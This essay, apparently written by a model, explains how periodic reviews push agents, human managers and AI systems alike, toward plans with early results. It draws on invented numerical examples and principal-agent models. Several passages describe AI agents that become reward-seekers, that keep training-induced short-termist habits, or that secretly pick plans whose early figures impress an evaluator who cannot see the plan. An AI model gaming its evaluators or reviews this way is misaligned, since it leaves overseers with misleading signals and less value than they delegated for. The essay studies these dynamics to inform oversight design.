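# Why agents reviewed at short intervals neglect long-term plans

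## Periodic review and the choice between early and late results

Delegation means giving someone else a piece of work and some freedom to decide how to do it. Economists call the party that delegates the "principal" and the party that does the work the "agent". Shareholders delegate to a chief executive, research funders delegate to laboratories, and people and firms now delegate to AI agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

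The principal and the agent seldom want exactly the same thing. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, describe three resulting costs. The principal spends money on monitoring, which includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observing the agent. The agent may spend money on assurances of good conduct. Even then, some loss remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best.

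In a periodic review, the principal looks at the results so far and makes a decision based on them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) lists this as one form of monitoring, alongside continuous and event-triggered monitoring. As a side effect, periodic reviews can favor plans that produce results early over those that produce them late. An agent who expects a review next month may do better with a plan whose figures will look good by then, even if that plan is worth less in the end. Short-termism is the choice of a plan of lower total value because its early figures look better.

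The same problem arises in machines. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, the system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Reward resembles pay, but it alters the system itself rather than giving it a reason to act.

### Why principals review at all

Reviewing an agent less often could help it attend to long-term plans, but problems would also go unnoticed for longer. The agent may be idle, may have picked a bad plan, or may have made an early mistake that spoils everything built on it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage (2026)*, a study of how AI agents fail at long tasks, gives the example of an agent that drops its backups too early. The options for recovery shrink as the work goes on, so a principal who first looks at the end may find such a mistake too late to repair it.

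Reviews can also keep an agent working. In *Midterm Review*, Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026) model an agent who works or shirks in each of two phases, with noisy output and a limit on what the principal can pay. If the limit is high enough, a single payment at the end is enough to motivate the agent, and an interim review adds nothing. If the limit is low, the final payment alone may be too small to sustain effort throughout. A review partway through can then keep the agent working, because good early results earn easier terms for the rest of the work and poor ones can end it. But a review held almost at the start does harm, since there is hardly any output to judge.

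The agent in that model decides only whether to work and never chooses between a plan with early results and one with late results. The model therefore shows what a review can add but does not cover short-termism.

### Interval, window and stake

"Frequent review" can refer to how often the principal checks the agent's work, which results the principal counts, or what consequences depend on those results, and these can vary separately.

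The review interval is the time between two reviews. The measurement window is the period whose results a review counts. A manager who reports every quarter but earns a bonus based on the last five years has a short interval and a long window. The stake is what the review decides for the agent: pay, dismissal, continued funding or, in training, reward. A weekly progress call that has no consequences for the agent has a short interval and no stake.

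An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to distinguish them. An agent picks one of two plans at the start and follows it for four periods.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short plan: return in the period | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Long plan: return in the period | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Short plan: running total | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Long plan: running total | 0 | 1 | 6 | 16 |

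The long plan is worth 16 and the short plan 10, so an agent that picks the short plan forgoes 6. But a principal who reviews the running total after every period sees the long plan behind by 4, 6 and 3 at the first three reviews, and ahead only at the fourth. The running total at an early review is a short-horizon signal, a figure that reflects early results and only part of a plan's final value.

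If only the interval changes, so that reviews come every two periods, the long plan has one bad review instead of three, but it is the worst of them, 1 against 7. Only an interval of four periods eliminates it. CFA Institute (2025), an association of investment professionals, similarly questions whether an extra three months between company reports would change managers' decisions much, since investment horizons can be much longer than reporting cycles.

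If the principal still reviews after every period but counts only the latest period's return, the long plan scores 0 against 4, 1 against 3, 5 against 2 and 10 against 1, so it leads from the third review. Whether a short window hurts long plans therefore depends on which part of the work it covers, and the harm comes from covering only the start.

Software that tunes other software can also perform poorly when it is judged over too short a period. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied procedures that automatically set a neural network's learning rate, the size of the adjustment it makes at each training step. Full training takes thousands of steps, but when the procedures were judged over 100, they set learning rates that were too small by several powers of ten.

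The agent's stake can matter most. Suppose the agent receives a fixed share of each period's return, nobody can end the job early, and the agent values late pay as much as early pay. The long plan then earns the agent a share of 16 instead of a share of 10, and a review after every period does no harm. Suppose instead that, with the same reviews and returns, the principal pays a bonus at each review to whichever agent has the higher running total. The short plan then wins three of the four bonuses.

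In this example, the short plan is the right choice if the work will stop after three periods, because it returns 9 in that time and the long plan returns 6. The principal also has good reason to worry about a return of 0 at the first review, because an idle agent, which returns 0 in every period, looks the same at that point as a patient one.

### Three routes to the short plan

The agent may choose the short plan knowingly, because it has worked out that this plan will score better at the next review. *The scientific game*, an article on incentives in research, describes scientists under extreme competition who shift their attention from the research to the metrics others use to judge it. It cites evidence that pressure to publish leads researchers to pad their reference lists and add honorary authors. An AI system could do something similar. *The behavioral selection model for predicting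 AI motivations*, an essay on what training does to AI systems, calls a system a reward-seeker if it picks actions because it believes they will lead to high reward.

Training may also shape an agent to take the short plan without any such reasoning. If a training process runs the four-period job many times and sets the reward equal to the first period's return, starting the short plan earns 4 and starting the long plan earns 0. Training therefore strengthens whatever inside the system led it to start the short plan. The essay's example is a circuit that makes an AI grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit, even if the circuit contains no concept of reward. A system trained this way may keep starting the short plan even where no one will ever review it.

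Reviews may also lead to neglect of long-term plans by removing the agents that follow them. Suppose ten agents follow the short plan and ten follow the long plan, and a principal keeps the ten with the higher totals at the first review. All ten agents on the long plan are removed. Only agents on the short plan remain, even though none of them changed its behavior or considered the review. Together they return 100 over the four periods, while the ten removed agents would have returned 160.

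Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated this last process. In their model, laboratories that publish more pass their methods on to more new laboratories, careful work slows publication, and no scientist cheats. Effort fell over time and the share of false findings rose. For *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, by Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), a programmer rewrote the program from the published description without first looking at the original code. The new version gave the same main result and exposed one coding error, which did not change the conclusion.

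A simulation can show that a mechanism works, but not how much of real life it explains. Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, in papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power for small effects was 0.24 and did not improve over that period, despite repeated appeals for better practice. This is consistent with the removal of careful laboratories but, as Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge, equally consistent with researchers knowingly choosing low-powered studies.

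Machine learning offers a case that is easier to measure. Engineers choosing among many possible settings for a model often use successive halving, in which they start training with all of them, check the results at intervals, and typically drop the worse half each time. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, point out that this can discard "slow starters" that would have finished best. *LCDB 1.1 (2025)*, a database of learning curves (records of how performance changes as training proceeds), includes a test of halving on two groups of methods. Halving almost always picked the best method or the runner-up in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did significantly worse in the group whose curves crossed often. The running totals in the four-period example also cross, between the third and fourth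 reviews.

Leniency made a large difference. In simulations by Lin and colleagues that began with 256 candidates, the best candidate survived in all 100 trials when halving stopped with 32 or more left.

According to *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), AI agents already face this kind of selection. A training loop can carry the rewarded copies of a model into the next round and drop the rest, and a customer gives the next job to the copy that completed the last one. The paper models a conflict between finishing a task and obeying a rule, not a choice between early and late results. But its point that selection acts on what an agent does, whatever objectives its designers gave it, still applies here.

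Training and removal overlap, since reinforcement learning is itself a kind of selection among patterns of behaviour inside one system. But the route that produced the drift matters to a principal who wants to undo it. If the principal scraps the first three reviews and keeps only the last, an agent that knowingly chose the short plan should switch to the long one. An agent with a trained habit may keep following the short plan until someone retrains it. If the reviews removed the patient agents, there may be none left to take up the long plan. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on AI motivations, argues more generally that AI systems can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards, depending on what drove the behaviour.

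### Unwilling or unable

An agent can also miss the long plan's 16 because it cannot carry out the plan. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* distinguishes evaluations of capability, which is what an agent is able to do, from evaluations of propensity, which is what it tends to do in actual use. All three routes above concern propensity.

AI agents still fail at long tasks because they lack capability. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, gave AI agents a simulated software company to run for 500 days, with $1 million to start, and graded them only on the cash they held at the end. Running out of money ended a run early, but no reviewer judged the interim figures. Most of the models struggled to reach day 500 without going bankrupt. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above their starting balance, and a program that followed fixed rules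 beat all of them. The agents had no interim review to satisfy, so a deliberate choice to favor early results is a poor explanation for these failures, though habits from earlier training are harder to rule out.

Some of this incapacity looks just like short-termism from outside. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, had AI agents answer questions by moving link by link through a network of facts. Each agent had a map guaranteed to contain a correct route. Some first steps were traps that scored well immediately but led to poor routes, and agents that chose one step at a time often took them. The different methods of choosing steps did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all failed when the researchers forced a trap. Simulating a few steps ahead before choosing reduced the problem considerably. These tests mostly used Llama 3.1 8B,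 a small model, so the rates may not apply to the strongest systems.

In the four-period example, an agent of this type would compare 4 with 0 and start the short plan, even if it expected no review. Looking two or three periods ahead would not change its choice, because the short plan still leads by 7 to 1 after two periods and 9 to 6 after three. It would choose the long plan only if it looked ahead to the fourth period.

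*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns (2025)* treats execution, or carrying out steps already decided, as a skill separate from planning, and warns that language models would make mistakes over a long run of steps even if their planning were flawless.

An unwilling agent may need later reviews, or reviews that count later results, while an agent that makes mistakes may need its work checked sooner. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need (2026)*, many existing tests of AI propensities fail to distinguish unwillingness from mistakes when tasks vary in difficulty.

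One way to separate an agent's preference for early results from its ability to carry out a long plan is to offer it a choice that involves no work. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model (2026)* uses forced choices between two rewards that differ in size and delay, a standard method in behavioural economics, because such choices isolate preference from effort, attention and planning. However, a hypothetical answer has no consequences for the model and may not match what it does on a real job. A more direct test is to give the same agent the same job under two schedules, one with a review after every period and one with a single review at the end. If the agent completes the long plan only under the second schedule, lack of ability does not explain its failure under the first.

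## How early figures mislead an evaluator who cannot see the plan

In the four-period example, the long plan returns 0 in its first period. A principal who knew that the agent had started the long plan would expect that 0 and think no worse of the agent for it. But principals often see only the results, so they have to guess which plan produced them and judge the results in light of that guess. An agent can exploit this by secretly choosing the plan with the better early figures. Economic models show that this can happen even when the principal is fully rational and foresees it, which leaves the principal worse off and the agent no better off.

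### Rating an agent on one early result

Suppose an agent takes on a job whose prospects are equally likely to be good or bad, and nobody can observe which. At an early review, an evaluator sees only whether the work has had a first success. The agent's rating is the probability the evaluator then assigns to the prospects being good. The agent wants a high rating and can follow a short plan or a long one. The short plan is worth less in the end but is more likely to bring an early success.

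| Chance of an early success | Good prospects | Bad prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Long plan | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Short plan | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If the evaluator expects the long plan, an early success leads to a rating of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71, and an early failure to one of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or 0.38. An agent who follows the long plan has an early success with probability 0.35, the average of 0.5 and 0.2, so the expected rating is 0.35 × 0.71 + 0.65 × 0.38, or 0.50. This equals the probability of good prospects before the work began, as it must when the evaluator has guessed the plan correctly.

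If the agent secretly switches to the short plan, the probability of an early success rises to 0.75. The evaluator still assumes the agent is following the long plan, under which early successes are rarer and therefore more impressive. The expected rating rises to 0.75 × 0.71 + 0.25 × 0.38, or 0.63.

An evaluator who expects the short plan is harder to impress, giving a rating of only 0.60 after a success and 0.20 after a failure. An agent on the short plan again has an expected rating of 0.50, while an agent on the long plan has an expected rating of 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.34.

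| Agent's expected rating | Agent follows the long plan | Agent follows the short plan |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator expects the long plan | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Evaluator expects the short plan | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The short plan brings the higher rating whichever plan the evaluator expects. A rational evaluator will therefore expect the short plan, and the agent's expected rating returns to 0.50. It would have been the same if both sides could have relied on the long plan, so the agent gains nothing by switching, and the principal loses the extra value of the long plan.

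Neither the agent nor the evaluator can fix this alone. If the agent becomes patient while the evaluator still expects the short plan, the expected rating drops to 0.34. If the evaluator goes back to expecting patience, the agent can gain by switching to the short plan, and the evaluator will overrate the work. A promise to be patient should not persuade a rational evaluator, because an agent on the short plan would make the same promise.

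Switching plans benefits the agent only when the evaluator cannot see which plan it is following. If the evaluator could see the plan, the expected rating would be 0.50 under either one.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models such a trap on the stock market. In the model, investors are rational and managers care about the share price, yet the managers still sacrifice the future. Many economists had doubted that this could happen, arguing that inflated earnings are unlikely to fool investors systematically, so managers who sacrifice the future would only lower their own share price.

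Earnings in the model have a lasting part, which drifts up or down over the years, and a temporary part, which is noise. Neither managers nor investors can observe the two separately. High earnings this year are therefore some evidence of high earnings in later years, so investors pay more for the shares when earnings are high.

The manager can also raise this year's earnings by secretly "borrowing" from next year's, which reduces next year's earnings by more than the amount gained. The manager might sell an asset too early or skip an investment that would have paid well. One of Stein's examples of such an investment is extra staff time for looking after clients, which builds loyalty over the years but looks like an ordinary running cost in the accounts. Another is keeping prices low for a while to gain market share when customers find it hard to switch suppliers. A manager who wants better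 figures now will set prices too high.

If the manager borrows an amount b this year, next year's earnings fall by c(b). The first dollar costs 1 + r next year, where r is the rate at which shareholders discount future earnings, and each further dollar costs more than the one before. The company is therefore worth most if the manager borrows nothing. But each year the manager sells a fraction s of their shares at the market price and keeps the rest. Stein gives several reasons a manager might care about the current price, such as the risk of a takeover that would force a sale, or the company's need to raise money by issuing stock.

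How much the manager borrows also depends on w, the weight that investors give to the latest earnings when they forecast later ones. An extra dollar of reported earnings raises the forecast for every future year by w dollars, which raises the share price by w/r. The manager keeps borrowing until the next-year cost of the last dollar, written c′(b), satisfies

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − s) × (1 + s·w/r).

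If the manager sells no shares, s is 0 and the right-hand side is 1 + r, so the manager borrows nothing. If r is 10%, the manager sells 10% of the shares, and w is 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.83. The manager will then give up as much as $1.83 of next year's earnings to report one more dollar this year, when $1.10 would be a fair exchange. This means the manager turns down hidden investments that return less than 83% a year.

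Investors in the model cannot see the borrowing, but they can work out how much a manager in this position will borrow, and they adjust the reported earnings upward to correct for it. Each year's earnings include a new loan from next year but are reduced by a larger repayment of last year's loan, so on average the company reports less than it would if the manager had never borrowed.

The manager would still lose by stopping. That year, repaying the old loan would reduce earnings, with no new loan to offset it. Investors would assume that the manager had borrowed as usual, and would blame the shortfall on a decline in the business. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

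The size of w affects how much pressure managers are under to inflate current earnings. In the model, the pressure is greatest where those earnings are a good guide to the future. One might expect the opposite, but where earnings are a poor guide, investors give them little weight, so the manager gains little by inflating them. Stein uses this to explain why young technology companies can have high share prices while losing money. Their future depends on products that do not exist yet, and investors know that this year's earnings have little bearing on it. The temptation to inflate earnings is stronger in an established business, where they are a better guide.

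The model also implies that the stock market can discourage investment even though share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments. A manager who turns down everything below a very high return will announce only excellent projects, so investors should be all the more pleased to hear of them. Some economists had taken the price rises as evidence that the market does not discourage investment. Steady spending on factories is also weak evidence for that conclusion, because investors can see this spending in the accounts and managers therefore have the least reason to cut it.

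Pressure from investors can also do good. Economists who worry more about wasteful managers see takeover threats and tight budgets as useful discipline. Stein accepts that there are arguments on both sides, and objects only to the assumption that pressure will remove the bad investments and leave the good ones alone.

### Four reporting rules

Stein's managers report every period, so his model cannot show whether less frequent reports would help. *How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2012) compares companies that differ only in when they report. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2014.

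In the model, a manager can invest in a short project, invest in a long project, or do nothing. The two projects cost the same. Both make money if business conditions are good and lose money if they are bad, but the long project is worth more than the short one in either case. The short project's only advantage is that it tends to bring in more cash by date 1, though by date 2 the long project tends to have brought in more in total. Before deciding, the manager receives some private information about how likely good conditions are.

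The shareholders will all sell before the projects have run their course. Each sells at date 1 with probability α and otherwise at date 2, so α measures how impatient they are. The manager simply does what is best for these shareholders, and maximises

α × (expected share price at date 1) + (1 − α) × (expected share price at date 2).

This sets aside any worry the manager might have about pay or a career and leaves only the problem of inference. Investors can see whether the company has invested and how much, but they cannot see which project the manager chose or what the manager knew.

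Gigler and colleagues begin with a benchmark in which investors see everything, including the choice of project. In that case, the manager never chooses the short project, however impatient the shareholders are. The price at date 1 already includes the cash that investors expect later, so choosing the short project would lower the expected price at both dates by the same amount. Shareholder impatience, which is often blamed for short-termism, does no harm in this model unless investors also lack information.

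In the next case, investors cannot see the project and the company never reports its results. No manager then invests, even one with excellent private information. If investors trusted managers to invest only when the outlook was good, and paid a high price for any company that invested, every manager would invest, including those with the worst outlook, because no report would ever expose them. Investors would therefore have to treat each investment as average. In the model, the average investment loses money, so investing would lower the share price and managers would not do it. If the average investment made money instead, all managers would invest, including those who should not. Either way, the manager's private information goes unused, which is a strong argument for having some reports.

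A single report at date 2, giving the total cash received by then, solves much of the problem. Investors see no results at date 1, so the price then is the same whichever project the manager has chosen. The choice can affect only the price at date 2, by which time the long project tends to have brought in more cash. A manager who invests therefore always chooses the long project, whatever α is and whatever investors expect.

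The late report allows some bad investments. Investors at date 1 cannot tell a doubtful project from an excellent one, so they pay a price based on the average. A manager who privately expects a project to make a small loss can still, by investing in it, benefit the shareholders who sell at date 1, before the report comes out. The more impatient the shareholders are, the more of these investments the manager makes.

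### When two reports favour the short project

The remaining case is a company that reports at both dates. The manager now faces a real conflict, because the short project raises the expected price at date 1 and the long project raises the expected price at date 2. If Δ₁ is the gain at date 1 from choosing the short project and Δ₂ is the gain at date 2 from choosing the long one, the manager chooses the long project when

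α × Δ₁ ≤ (1 − α) × Δ₂.

As in the rating example, the gains depend on what investors expect, because their expectations change how they interpret the same cash figure. There are therefore two thresholds for α, called α\* and α\*\*. If investors expect the long project, the manager will choose it when α is at most α\*. If they expect the short project, the manager will choose it when α is at least α\*\*. When α is above both thresholds, the short project is the only stable outcome.

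Adding a second review to the rating example can show how this works. Suppose the chances of success there are the reverse of those at the first review, so they are 0.9 and 0.6 under the long plan and 0.5 and 0.2 under the short one. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the second rating depends only on the second result. The agent gives weight α to the first rating and 1 − α to the second.

If the evaluator expects the long plan, an agent that switches to the short plan gains 0.13 at the first review and loses 0.16 at the second, so it benefits from switching only if α is above 0.55. If the evaluator expects the short plan, an agent that stays with the long plan loses 0.16 at the first review and gains 0.13 at the second, so it benefits from staying only if α is below 0.45.

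| Weight on the first rating | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Follows the long plan, whatever the evaluator expects |
| Between 0.45 and 0.55 | Follows the plan that the evaluator expects |
| Above 0.55 | Follows the short plan, whatever the evaluator expects |

In the middle range, two evaluators with identical agents and review schedules can get different results, because each gets the behavior they expect, whether that is patience or short-termism. With other numbers, the thresholds can fall in the opposite order. Neither expectation is then stable between the thresholds, and the manager in the model has to choose between the projects at random.

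The example does not have this problem without the first review. The first rating is then 0.50 for everyone, because the evaluator has learned nothing yet. The long plan gives the higher rating at the second review, whichever plan the evaluator expects.

Gigler and colleagues need two assumptions to get such clear-cut thresholds. The first is that bad conditions reduce both projects' cash flows equally, so the manager's private information does not affect which project looks better. The rating example has the same feature, since bad prospects cut the chance of success by 0.3 under either plan. The second is that the manager's preference changes only once as α rises, which they assume because the rest of the model does not guarantee it. But the main result does not depend on the exact thresholds. The manager prefers the short project when nearly all the weight is on date 1 and the long project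 when nearly all of it is on date 2.

### What frequent reports add

Frequent reports also have an advantage in this model. A manager with a doubtful project expects the report at date 1 to disappoint investors, which removes some of the benefit of investing in it. As long as shareholders are patient enough for the long project to survive, frequent reports reduce bad investments with no offsetting drawback, so Gigler and colleagues conclude that frequent reporting is strictly better in that case.

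If the shareholders are impatient enough to bring about the short project, it is less clear which reporting rule is better. The company loses the difference in value between the two projects every time it invests. It may avoid some bad investments in return, but the model does not determine which reporting rule leads to more of them in this case. Gigler and colleagues give a condition under which infrequent reporting is certain to be better. It compares the value the long project would add with the largest possible loss from bad investments, which would occur if every manager with a poor outlook went ahead.

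This finding is narrower than some accounts suggest. Chicago Booth Review's *Haresh Sapra on the dangers of forcing companies to report financial information* (2014), a summary from the university of one of the four economists, presents the paper as showing that investors' short attention spans hurt long-term returns. The paper shows only that this can happen under stated conditions, and it has no data on how often real shareholders are impatient enough for it to happen.

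The model also simplifies what reports contain. It assumes that the total at date 2 is as informative as separate figures for each period, which removes one possible advantage of frequent reports. But it also assumes that the figures are accurate, which leaves out a possible further disadvantage. Gigler and colleagues point out that a shorter measurement window would make accounting errors worse. They cite earlier models in which such errors distort share prices and push managers to cut worthwhile investments that investors cannot observe directly.

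Gigler and colleagues argue that shareholders could not avoid the problem by paying the manager only for long-run cash, because such a contract would not last. Its purpose would be to convince future buyers of the shares that the manager will choose the long project. Once the buyers believed it, the current shareholders would profit from a secret switch to the short project, so they would want to undo the contract. The buyers cannot prevent this, because they have not yet bought any shares and cannot yet be identified.

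This last difficulty arises only in companies whose owners plan to sell. A principal who plans to keep the work until it is finished has no reason to want a misleading early figure, and can gain from a binding promise to judge the agent on late results. But that principal can still create the rating trap by attaching consequences to an early review when the plan is hidden.

### Early results that leak out

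In the Gigler model, a company that does not report at date 1 gives investors no information about its early results. Kim (2022) questions this because some investors do their own research, and the share price moves when they trade on what they find. Early results can therefore affect the price at date 1 without any report, and the manager again has a reason to choose the short project.

Kim finds that short-termism can even increase as mandatory reports become less frequent, provided that the reports are noisy enough. If the company stays silent, private research becomes more valuable, so investors do more of it. This finding might help explain why studies of real companies have had mixed results.

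Kim's argument is about stock markets, but a principal who cancels an early review could run into a similar problem. If the principal can still look at a dashboard or hear from colleagues how the work is going, and lets this influence what happens to the agent, the agent has as much reason as before to make the early figures look good.

In these models, the temptation to switch arises when a principal knows the early results but not the plan. It disappears when the principal also knows the plan, as in the benchmark where investors see everything. A principal who wants to protect long plans could therefore learn more about what the agent is doing instead of learning less about the early results. However, the managers in these models have knowledge that outsiders would find hard to obtain or interpret.

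### Laboratory tests

Experiments can vary only the reporting frequency, which is hard to do with real companies. Two experiments have tested whether people behave as the models predict, but only one still counts as evidence.

Bhojraj and Libby ran the earlier experiment, described in *Capital market pressure, disclosure frequency-induced earnings/cash flow conflict, and managerial myopia* (2005). They asked experienced financial managers to choose between projects in which higher near-term earnings meant lower total cash flow. They reported that the managers chose near-term earnings more often when the company was about to issue stock. Under that pressure, changing the reporting frequency reduced or increased short-termism depending on how it altered the pattern of reported earnings. Gigler and colleagues cited the experiment in support of their theory, but summarized it more simply, as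 showing short-termism under strong price pressure and frequent reports.

*The Accounting Review* retracted the article in 2015. Martin records the retraction in *The Accounting Review 2015*, an index of that year's issues. The reported findings therefore cannot support the theory, and older papers that rely on them lose that part of their evidence.

Davis, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, ran a newer experiment on the same trade-off, varying how often reports came out and observing the resulting investment decisions. In the models, frequent reports increase short-termism but may also reduce bad investments. In the experiment, frequent reporting increased short-termism only modestly and did not reduce the overinvestment that occurred when reports were infrequent.

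The modest effect suggests that the trap is real but weaker among people than among the perfectly calculating managers in the theory. Some participants may not work out how other people will interpret an early figure, and some may work it out but not want to exploit it. Frequent reports also failed to provide the discipline they are supposed to, even in a simple setting, which weakens the case for them.

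Davis and colleagues also let participants announce their investment plans without being bound by them. These announcements reduced overinvestment, but only when reports were infrequent. In theory they should not have helped at all, for the same reason that a promise does not help the agent in the rating example. Some people may dislike breaking their word even when nothing holds them to it. If so, a principal who reviews rarely could benefit from asking human agents to state their plans in advance.

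## Pay, dismissal and funding that depend on interim results

Stein's managers wanted a high share price because they had shares to sell. Most agents have no shares to sell, but their pay, jobs and funding can still depend on early results. Any of these stakes can push even a patient agent toward early results.

### Reputation and future pay

Employers seldom know how able a new manager is, so they learn from results and adjust the manager's pay accordingly. In *Managerial Incentives for Short-Term Results*, Narayanan (1985) showed that this can lead managers to choose early profits over decisions that would serve shareholders better. The managers in the model know things about their decisions that shareholders do not. A quick profit improves a manager's reputation and raises their wages sooner. The temptation is weaker for managers who are experienced, have long contracts or work in riskier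 firms.

A later model helps explain these differences. In Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's ability at the start. Results depend on ability, effort and luck, and employers pay for what they expect the manager to produce. A good result therefore raises later pay, which gives the manager a reason to work hard even without a bonus. Employers realize this and allow for the extra effort when they judge results, just as Stein's investors allow for hidden borrowing. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the model, but the results remained qualitatively the same.

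Holmstrom's manager chooses how hard to work, but the rule employers use to learn from results also applies when an agent chooses between plans. Suppose employers start out as uncertain about an agent's ability as they are about the luck in one period's result. When they estimate ability, they then give each result a weight of 1/2 after one period, 1/3 after two, 1/4 after three, and so on. If pay always follows the latest estimate, the part of pay that comes from past results is their sum divided by the number of the current period.

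| Pay in | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total so far, short plan | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Total so far, long plan | 0 | 1 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Divided by | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Extra pay from the long plan | −2 | −2 | −0.75 | +1.2 | +1 |

By the end of period 4, the short plan has paid the agent 4.75 more than the long plan. The long plan pays better from period 5 on, but its advantage shrinks as newer results dilute the old ones. The agent has to stay until period 10 to earn more in total from the long plan. This holds whichever plan employers expect, as long as they cannot see which one the agent has chosen.

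If the agent already has eight results on record, each new result moves the estimate less. The short plan's early advantage falls from 4.75 to about 1.2, and the long plan is ahead by period 7. The effect is the same when results depend much more on luck, which fits Narayanan's finding about risky firms. A long contract also helps, by delaying the first pay adjustment. If pay cannot change until period 5, that adjustment rests on totals of 10 for the short plan and 16 for the long plan, so the short plan never has an advantage.

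Holmstrom found that a manager's concern for reputation can help or hurt, depending on how closely the returns to the manager's career match the returns to the firm. This concern fades toward the end of a career, but other rewards can take its place. Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, studied contracts that defer pay to limit the manipulation of results, and found that managers would still manipulate results more in their last years in office.

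Some managers may instead prefer projects that are too long. In Thakor's *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value* (2020), long projects let managers take more from the firm for themselves, so some firms are worth more if they insist on short ones. Choosing a short project for this reason is not short-termism. The model implies that principals cannot treat an agent's enthusiasm for a long plan as evidence that the plan is good.

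### Rewards for the part that can be measured

Pay that depends on results also affects how agents divide their attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to spend less time encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests do not cover.

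In the model, an agent divides effort between a task the principal can measure and one the principal cannot. The agent finds an hour of either task equally taxing. The principal pays a rate α for measured results, on top of a fixed wage. Since an hour on the unmeasured task earns nothing extra, any positive α leads the agent to put every hour into the measured one. If α is zero, the agent has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the principal asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people work willingly up to a point, so the agent still does some work for the fixed wage alone.

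If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract contains no reward for results, even if the measurement is accurate and the agent does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this explains why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder offered such a bonus would hurry, and the homeowner could not easily measure the loss of care.

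In less extreme cases, the best rate depends on how much the two tasks compete. Suppose an extra unit of measured effort is worth 1 to the principal but displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, which is worth 2 per unit. The gain and loss cancel, so the principal should not reward the measured task. If the extra unit displaces less than half a unit, some reward is worthwhile. If effort on one task makes the other easier, the principal should reward the measured task more strongly than if the two were unrelated.

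A principal who reviews early can measure early results but not the later value that the agent is building. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply their argument to this case using fast-food chains such as McDonald's, which owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-run value and loses money by neglecting it. A strong reward for this year's sales would draw a hired manager's attention away from that value, because the manager has no stake in it. The pattern fits the theory but does not test it, since franchisees and hired managers may differ in other ways.

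Managers paid only in cash invest too little in the long term, and those paid only in stock invest too much, according to Narayanan's *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon* (1996).

### How the risk of dismissal works like discounting

A late result is worth nothing to an agent who has already lost the job. Each review that the agent might fail therefore makes any later results worth less to the agent.

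Suppose the agent in the four-period example receives a fixed share of each period's return while employed. An agent who follows the short plan passes every review, and one who follows the long plan passes each review with probability s. If there is a review after each of the first three periods, the agent must pass one review to receive a share of the long plan's return of 1, two to receive a share of the 5 and three to receive a share of the 10. The long plan is then worth s + 5s² + 10s³, which exceeds the short plan's 10 only if s is above about 0.83. If the only interim review comes after period 2, the long plan is worth 1 + 15s, which exceeds 10 if s is above 0.6.

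| Chance of surviving each review | Long plan with three interim reviews | Long plan with one, after period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 14.5 |
| 0.8 | 9.1 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 6.6 | 11.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 10 |

Models of impatience usually multiply each reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay. The risk of dismissal has the same effect on the long plan, with s as the discount factor, even though this agent is not impatient.

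Fewer reviews help because each one brings a separate risk. At s = 0.83, an agent facing three reviews has a 57% chance of reaching the last period, close to the 60% the agent needs with a single review. A principal who replaces three reviews with one strict review may therefore achieve nothing. A review after period 2 is also likely to be strict, because the long plan looks worst then. If the same supervisor conducts all three reviews and either understands the long plan or does not, the three verdicts will agree. The long plan is then worth 16s, and s above 0.625 is enough even with three reviews.

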